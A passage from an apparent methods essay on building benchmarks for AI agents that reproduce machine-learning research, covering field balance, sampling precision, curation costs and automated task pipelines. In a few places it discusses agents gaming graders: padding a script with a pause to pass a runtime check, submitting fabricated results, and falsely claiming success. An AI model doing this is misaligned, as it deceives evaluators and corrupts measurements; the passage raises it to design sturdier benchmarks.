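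*NatureBench* has a similar limitation. Among the ten agents tested, the typical agent matched the published result in 60% of attempts on relational reasoning (tasks about connections in graphs and networks) and 18% on biomedical modeling. The agents largely agreed on which fields were hardest, which is good evidence that some tasks are harder for all of them. But relational reasoning has only five tasks, and testing more agents on those five can't show whether other relational problems are as easy.

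The same caution applies to its finding that tasks spanning several disciplines are harder. Agents matched the published result in 28.0% of attempts on these tasks and 33.1% on the others. Only 15 tasks span several disciplines, so if agents always solved one that they now always fail, the rate for these tasks would rise by 6.7 points, which is more than the 5.1-point gap.

### How filters change the mix

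Filtering can turn a broad pool of candidate papers into a narrow benchmark. Suppose the pool has 400 language papers, 400 vision papers and 200 time-series papers. If 2% of the language papers, 10% of the vision papers and 20% of the time-series papers pass the filters, the benchmark gets 8, 40 and 40 tasks. Language falls from 40% of the pool to 9% of the benchmark, even though no filter specifically excludes language papers.

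Limits on access and runtime favor fields with small public datasets and short training, so differences like these are likely. DeltaML-Bench repeatedly uses Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ETTh1, which fits this pattern. But it doesn't report the fields of its roughly 380 candidates, so readers can't separate the effect of the filters from that of the initial mix of papers.

*SUPER* has hundreds of tasks from text-based repositories, so language repositories are usable even though *DeltaML-Bench* has only one language task. But *SUPER* could shrink its experiments, while *DeltaML-Bench* needs the full ones, which probably excludes many more papers that train large language models.

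For *NatureBench*, Wang and colleagues collected about 5,500 papers from ten journals. They kept only research articles with a machine-learning task that a program could score and complete public data of no more than 50 GB. After all the checks, four of the journals had no tasks left, while *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Nature Methods* and *Nature Computational Science* supplied 78 of the 90 tasks. The benchmark covers several sciences, but mainly the parts that already look like machine learning.

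Siegel and colleagues deliberately balanced the fields in CORE-Bench. Code Ocean had 1,259 computer-science capsules in Python or R, 270 in social science and 128 in medicine. A proportional sample of 90 papers would have included about 68 from computer science, 15 from social science and 7 from medicine. They aimed for similar numbers from each field but ended up with 37, 28 and 25, because too few social science and medicine papers met all the criteria.

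Builders can avoid accidentally distorting the mix of fields by recording each candidate's field before filtering and setting a target for each field. At the pass rates in the example above, finding 20 tasks would take 100 candidates for time series and 1,000 for language. If screening that many is impractical, the builder can at least publish the number of papers in each field before and after every filter.

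### Equal or proportional shares

Once enough papers pass, the builder must decide how many to take from each field. Equal allocation takes the same number from every field, while proportional allocation matches each field's share of the benchmark to its share of the research the builder wants to represent.

Salunkhe and colleagues gave RECLAIM's tiers nearly equal numbers of papers to measure the success rate in each with equal precision. Sampling in proportion to each tier's size would have included only about a dozen papers without code. Readers can still calculate an average for the whole conference by weighting each tier's success rate by its published share (33% Run, 44% Retrain and 13% Reimplement).

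The same method works for fields:

overall success rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + Wₖpₖ

Each W is a field's share of the research in question, and each p is the agent's success rate in that field. The shares have to add up to 1. RECLAIM's three shares add up to 0.90, because the other 10% of papers were unsuitable, so each must first be divided by 0.90.

Suppose half of all papers are about vision, 40% about language and 10% about graphs. An agent succeeds on 40% of vision tasks, 60% of language tasks and 20% of graph tasks. In a benchmark with equal numbers of each, its plain average would be 40%. The weighted average is:

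0.5 × 40% + 0.4 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 46%

The choice of allocation also affects the uncertainty. If the benchmark has 60 tasks and the agent tries each one once, the standard errors are:

| | Equal shares (20, 20, 20) | Proportional shares (30, 24, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 11.0 points | 8.9 points |
| Language | 11.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Graphs | 8.9 points | 16.3 points |
| Weighted average | 7.1 points | 6.2 points |

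Equal shares make the overall figure slightly less precise, but they nearly halve the uncertainty for graphs, so they are usually better for a benchmark meant to compare fields. Proportional shares make more sense when the builder cares only about the overall rate, and they let readers use the unweighted average.

Weighting can't make up for having almost no tasks in a field. If language papers made up 30% of machine-learning research, reweighting DeltaML-Bench to match would raise GPT-5's success rate with ARG from 34% to 53%. More than half of that 53% would come from the benchmark's only language task, which is on news summarization.

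Weighting also assumes that the tasks in each field are typical of that field. If the only graph papers that pass the filters use small datasets, giving graphs the right weight doesn't make up for the missing graph papers that use large datasets.

The number of tasks a field needs depends on how precise its score should be. For an agent that succeeds about half the time, a margin of error of 20 percentage points requires about 24 tasks, and a margin of 10 points requires 96. With the 20-point margin, five fields would need 120 tasks, two and a half times as many as DeltaML-Bench has. Its 23 computer-vision tasks are almost enough for that margin, but none of its other fields comes close. A builder who can't build 120 tasks could cover two fields well, or cover all five and report only the overall score.

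## What human checking costs and what automation can replace

Builders pay for every paper they examine, including the ones they later reject. The cost of one task in the finished benchmark is therefore a sum over all the stages of selection:

cost per kept task = c₁ / (y₁ × y₂ × … × yₖ) + c₂ / (y₂ × … × yₖ) + … + cₖ / yₖ

Each c is the cost of putting one paper through a stage, and each y is the fraction of papers that pass that stage. Suppose automated screening costs $0.10 per paper and passes 20% of papers, and a human check then costs $50 per paper and passes half. To get one task, the builder screens ten papers and checks two by hand, for a total of $1 + $100 = $101. If a better screening method cost $1 per paper and still passed 20%, but three-quarters of those papers then passed the human check, the total would fall to about $73.

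### The cost of SUPER and DeltaML-Bench

*SUPER* paid freelance experts $6,580 for 50 solutions, or $131.60 each. It kept 45 of them (90%), so each kept task cost about $146. At the experts' rates of $30 to $40 an hour, $131.60 pays for 3.3 to 4.4 hours of work. The kept solutions average only 44 lines of code, so typing can't have taken much of that time.

The $146 doesn't include the builders' own work choosing the repositories, writing the tasks, testing the applicants, reviewing every solution and rerunning the experiments. If that work took an hour and a half per solution at $35 an hour, it would add $58 to each kept task and bring the total to just over $200.

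For DeltaML-Bench, Moukpe and colleagues report screening time but not cost. If all of their roughly 380 candidates took the full 15 to 20 minutes, screening took 95 to 127 hours, or 2.0 to 2.6 hours for each of the 48 kept tasks. At $35 an hour, that is $69 to $92 per task.

The real screening time may have been much shorter, because a missing module can end a check within minutes. If the 332 rejected repositories took five minutes each and the 48 kept ones took 20, the total would be about 44 hours, or less than one hour per kept task. This estimate excludes all work after screening. Each task also needed a container, a scoring script and tests for fabricated results, which could easily have taken longer than the screening.

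SUPER paid about twice as much per task as DeltaML-Bench's screening would have cost at the same wage. Each SUPER task came with an answer that an expert had obtained and the benchmark's builders had confirmed, while DeltaML-Bench's screening showed only that a training script started.

Computer time could have made up much of the difference. Salunkhe and colleagues assume a price of $2 per H100-hour, at which a 24-hour run costs $48. Running the original code once for all 48 tasks would have cost at most $2,304 if each task stayed within the 24-hour limit. Somebody would still have had to compare the scores and investigate the mismatches, but the training could have run unattended.

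Builders can also get more tasks from each paper they check. Counting SUPER's 152 smaller problems along with its 45 full tasks lowers the experts' cost to about $33 per task. But the builders had to extract the smaller problems by hand, and problems taken from the same solution provide less evidence than problems from different repositories.

### How well automatically generated tasks work

SUPER's 604 automatically generated tasks cost far less, but its builders judged only 81 of a sample of 100 feasible. Some of the others had missing resources, and some made no sense, such as one that required a text classification model to generate text.

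With a sample of 100, the 95% interval for the feasible share runs from about 72% to 87%. If 81% of the 604 tasks are feasible, about 115 are impossible and a perfect agent would score 81%. An agent that solves 90% of the feasible tasks would score 73%, and one that solves 80% would score 65%, so a ten-point difference in ability would appear as an eight-point difference in score.

If every agent fails all the impossible tasks, the expected order of the agents doesn't change, but there are fewer tasks that can separate them. The order can change if some agents get credit for impossible tasks. Suppose 19% of the tasks are impossible. An honest agent that solves 80% of the feasible tasks would score 64.8%. An agent that solves 70% of the feasible tasks, but also submits made-up results that pass the grader on half of the impossible ones, would score 66.2%.

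SUPER's measure of success on these tasks, called "script executed", requires the specified script to run for at least ten seconds without an error. To test this measure, the builders applied it to one agent's attempts at the 152 smaller problems, which have known answers. It agreed with the landmark measure, which looks for signs of progress in the output, in 90% of cases, and with the correctness of the final answer in 69%.

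That 69% is only about 11 points better than marking every attempt wrong, which would have agreed with accuracy roughly 58% of the time because the agent solved about 42% of these problems. Some scripts ran past ten seconds and failed much later, and others produced the right answer and then crashed while drawing a figure. The builders also warn that an agent that knew the rule could exploit it, which it might do by adding a pause to the script.

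The rankings hold up better. These are the five combinations of scaffold and model that the builders tested on all three sets, with the automatic results based on 250 of the 604 tasks:

| Scaffold and model | Expert tasks | Smaller problems | Automatic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, GPT-4o | 16.3% | 46.1% | 18.0% |
| ReAct-SUPER, GPT-4o | 14.4% | 41.6% | 18.8% |
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 12.2% | 37.0% | 14.0% |
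| ReAct-SUPER, GPT-4o mini | 5.6% | 31.5% | 14.8% |
| SWE-Agent, GPT-4o mini | 3.3% | 27.0% | 5.2% |

The agents rank in the same order on both checked sets. On the automatic set, two neighboring pairs swap places, each by 0.8 percentage points, or two tasks out of 250, which could easily be chance. The more serious difference is in the fourth row, where GPT-4o mini with ReAct-SUPER got less than half the expert-task score of GPT-4o with ReAct but slightly outscored it on the automatic tasks. The automatic tasks mostly test whether an agent can install the software and start an experiment, so a builder who used only these tasks could badly underestimate the larger model's advantage.

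### Pipelines that automate most of the selection

Several newer benchmarks, including RECLAIM, NatureBench and ResearchGym, use language models for most of the selection and people for a few decisions. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built *ResearchGym* by removing the main method from award-winning papers' repositories and asking agents to invent a competitive one.

| Benchmark | Papers at the start | Left after automated filtering | Papers in the benchmark | Main human work |
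|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECLAIM | 1,000 | 620 | 100 | Checking the evidence for 200 papers |
| NatureBench | About 5,500 | About 200 | 90 | Confirming major corrections and reviewing faulty tasks |
| ResearchGym | 1,387 | 90 | 5 | Choosing among 90 papers and preparing five repositories |

Salunkhe and colleagues stopped at their planned 100 papers, and Garikaparthi and colleagues wanted a few large tasks from different areas, so the final column of numbers doesn't measure how many papers were usable.

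For each of the 200 papers in RECLAIM's audit pool, Salunkhe and colleagues opened the classifier's evidence and gave their own verdict on each of its four answers. When they disagreed with the classifier, their verdict replaced its answer, and a program recalculated the paper's tier. They made the pool twice as large as the benchmark so they could replace rejected papers without starting another search.

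This audit is a good way to find papers that the classifier wrongly accepted. But people checked only papers from the 620 that passed, so they couldn't tell how many of the other 380 were usable.

NatureBench's pipeline, NatureGym, has more automated checks. According to *NatureBench*, language-model agents filter the papers, download the data and write a task package with a description, a scoring program and a container. They also remove anything that would reveal the paper's method. A separate automated review follows each stage, and a person confirms the most important corrections. Finished packages go through 36 further checks, some of which run a simple solver through the full scoring process.

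About 160 packages reached the last stage, in which agents attempted the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 first tried all of them without seeing the papers, which exposed leaked answers, distorted task descriptions and scoring programs that accepted shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then received the papers and tried to reproduce the published methods. After people reviewed those attempts, the builders dropped 45 tasks and repaired 17.

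The last stage removed about 70 of the 160 packages, or 44%, even though all of them had passed the automated checks. This is strong evidence that a package can look complete and run correctly but still be a bad task. Removing so many packages this late also multiplies the earlier work per remaining task by about 1.8.

When given the papers, Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published score, or beat it, on 30 of the final 90 tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 21. Both succeeded on 16, so at least one succeeded on 35. On those 16, the scores were typically within 1% of the published ones, which suggests that the tasks measure what the papers measured. The runs didn't confirm that the published score was attainable on the other 55 tasks. The builders attribute those failures to limited resources and the agents' abilities, and they may be right.

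For ResearchGym, GPT-5 filled in a form for each of 1,387 papers, recording details such as whether the code was public and how much graphics memory the experiments needed. Garikaparthi and colleagues checked 100 of these forms by hand. A program used the forms to discard papers that had no experiments, lacked public code or data, or needed more than 24 GB of graphics memory. People then assessed the remaining 90 papers and selected five.

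For those five, the builders removed each paper's method from the repository but kept the data, the simpler methods it was compared with and the evaluation code. They then temporarily restored the method and confirmed that it gave nearly the published scores. This shows that such scores are attainable with the benchmark's own data and scoring program, which NatureBench's agents could confirm for only some of its tasks. The process also takes a lot of work per paper. If assessing each of the 90 took half an hour, assessment would take nine hours per selected paper, not counting the time to prepare the repositories.

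Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) went further in automating the answers for *EXP-Bench*. They chose 51 influential papers from NeurIPS and ICLR 2024, judging influence by citations and GitHub activity. A language model extracted research questions and expected results from each paper, and an agent searched the repository for scripts that could answer them. The pipeline ran the scripts in a clean container and compared the output with the paper. If the run failed, the agent tried again. A person then checked the finished task against the paper and code, which is much quicker than writing a task from scratch.

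This produced 461 tasks, or about nine per paper. That spreads the work of understanding a repository over several tasks, but the 461 tasks provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. If the results of two tasks from the same paper had a correlation of 0.3, the whole benchmark would provide about as much evidence as 135 independent tasks.

Some extracted tasks had no matching scripts. For those, people checked that the research question agreed with the paper, but no run confirmed the answer. Errors in these tasks would be hard to notice at first, because the best agent completed only 0.5% of the tasks whose code the grader ran. Even if a tenth of the tasks were impossible, scores that low would barely change. The impossible tasks would matter a great deal once agents could solve most of the others, as happened with CORE-Bench.

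### Using agents to install and run the code

Installing the software takes much of the human time, so it is a natural job for agents. Their success rate depends on how success is defined. *Repo2Run* (2025) reports that its system built working environments for 361 repositories, a success rate of 86.0%. Fu, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Docker-Eval*, tested several models and agents on 40 repositories in nine programming languages, and none succeeded more than 37.7% of the time.

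*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither benchmark checks whether the code can use a GPU. It uses 44 recent machine-learning repositories and gives agents a container with no machine-learning libraries installed. When an agent finishes, hidden tests check whether the code runs on a CPU, on one GPU and, where the repository supports it, on two. The best agent passed the two-GPU test for 37.5% of the repositories that supported it.

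People had already confirmed that all 44 repositories could run, so a builder who used that agent to screen for repositories that support several processors would have rejected more than 60% of the usable ones. Stronger agents will wrongly reject fewer, but the builder can't measure how many without testing some of the rejected repositories.

The agent's own report can't replace the hidden tests. Wang and colleagues found that agents made fewer false claims when they left a result blank instead of declaring success. Builders can therefore let the screening agent answer "unknown" and have a person check the repositories it marks that way.

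Agents can also try to reproduce the published number, and they are becoming cheap enough to do this for a whole pool of papers. RECLAIM's 396 runs cost $4,835 before grading, or about $12 per run and $66 per success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone reproduced 27 papers for $1,353, or about $50 each. That is roughly a third of what SUPER paid for an expert solution, although most of the RECLAIM experiments were larger. People should still check the successes because the automated grader made mistakes, and this checking reduces the savings.

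Automation's main advantage may be that it lets builders include repositories that nobody would pay a person to set up. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) describes SetUpAgent, a system that recreates the software an ordinary programming project used at a given time. Its builders used it to extend SWE-bench from 12 repositories to hundreds, and the median number of GitHub stars per repository fell from about 16,000 to 365.

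Agents' success rates were up to 60% lower on the new tasks than on SWE-bench. The abstract of *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* also mentions more complex fixes and poorer problem descriptions. The complex fixes are a real difficulty that a benchmark of famous projects lacked. Poor descriptions may be realistic too, but they can also leave out something the agent needs, so a low score could reflect either a hard task or missing information.

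### What an agent removes when it acts as a filter

If a benchmark keeps only repositories that an agent can run, it will overrepresent the ones that are easy for agents. Suppose a pool has 60 easy repositories and 40 hard ones, all usable. If the screening agent can run 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, it keeps 54 easy and 12 hard repositories, and the hard share falls from 40% to 18%.

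A different agent that can solve 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones would score 64% on the whole pool but about 73% on the repositories that passed the screening. An agent similar to the screening agent would probably gain even more, because the benchmark would over-represent the repositories it could handle.

NatureBench mostly avoids this problem because its builders used failed attempts to look for faults and kept tasks that were merely difficult. EXP-Bench is more prone to it because its pipeline gives priority to scripts that an agent has found and run. Its use of citations and GitHub activity also favors well-known repositories before any agent is involved.

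Human screening has a similar bias. SUPER told its experts to skip a repository if installing its software took more than an hour, and to stop after four hours on a task unless they got approval to continue. DeltaML-Bench gave its workers at most 20 minutes. Both benchmarks would therefore miss a repository that needs two days of repairs, although some researchers spend that long on one.

People can measure the bias by trying to run a random sample of the rejected repositories. If an agent rejects 300 and people get 15 of 50 sampled repositories to work, the agent has probably discarded about 90 usable ones. The builder can add the 15 to the benchmark and give each six times the normal weight, since each represents six rejected repositories. This saves the work of checking all 300, but the weighted tasks make the final score less precise.

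### One budget spent three ways

Suppose a builder has $10,000 and pays people $35 an hour. The builder could spend about $200 per task on expert solutions and careful review, as SUPER did, or $80 per task on a start-up check like DeltaML-Bench's. A third option is to have agents prepare 250 tasks at $12 each and spend the remaining $7,000 on human checks of 50 randomly chosen tasks, at four hours each.

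The comparison uses assumed fault rates of zero for the expert tasks, 20% for the lightly checked tasks and 30% for the automated ones. A task is faulty if every agent fails it because it is impossible or has the wrong answer. These rates are guesses, but the evidence suggests they aren't extreme. A fifth of SUPER's automatic tasks were infeasible, a third of CORE-Bench's original tasks had errors, and NatureGym's last stage removed 44% of its packages.

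The agent being tested solves 60% of the valid tasks:

| | Expert solutions | Start-up checks | Automation with an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 125 | 250 |
| Valid tasks | 50 | 100 | 175 |
| Expected score before correction | 60% | 48% | 42% |
| Expected score after correction | 60% | 48% | About 60% |
| Standard error of the final score | 6.9 points | 4.5 points | 6.2 points |
| Fields with at least 24 valid tasks | 2 | 4 | 7 |

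The start-up checks give the smallest standard error, but the score is 12 points too low, and this bias can't be detected from the results. Adding more lightly checked tasks would reduce the standard error without correcting the bias.

The audit lets the builder correct the automated benchmark's score. If people find that 35 of the 50 sampled tasks are valid, the builder divides the agent's 42% by 0.70 and gets 60%. This correction is uncertain because it depends on only 50 checks, so the standard error with 250 tasks is only slightly smaller than with the 50 expert tasks.

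The automated benchmark loses its advantage if about 36% of its tasks are faulty, because the two benchmarks' standard errors would then be equal. At NatureGym's faulty share of 44%, the automated benchmark's standard error would rise to 7.9 points. Builders should therefore audit a small first batch before paying for the rest, because fixing a common fault in the pipeline could improve the benchmark more than adding tasks.

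Automation does better at comparing agents because every agent faces the same faulty tasks. Suppose one agent solves 60% of the valid tasks and another solves 50%, and their successes on any given task are unrelated. The difference would be about 1.0 standard error with the expert solutions, 1.4 with the start-up checks and 1.9 with automation. This advantage depends on agents getting no credit for faulty tasks, so the grader must detect fabricated results.

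The automated benchmark can also cover more fields. It has enough valid tasks for seven fields at 24 tasks each, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points per field. Spreading the tasks evenly would keep the effective number of fields close to seven. But an audit of 50 tasks would check only about seven per field. If most of the faults were in biology, a single correction for the whole benchmark would leave the biology score too low.

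Expert solutions are probably the most realistic for difficult repositories, if the experts have enough time to repair them. Start-up checks favor code that installs quickly, and automation favors code that agents can handle. With automation, the builder could use ten of the 50 human checks on rejected repositories. This would increase the standard error from 6.2 to about 6.9 points, the same as for expert solutions, but it would give a rough idea of how many usable repositories the agents had missed.
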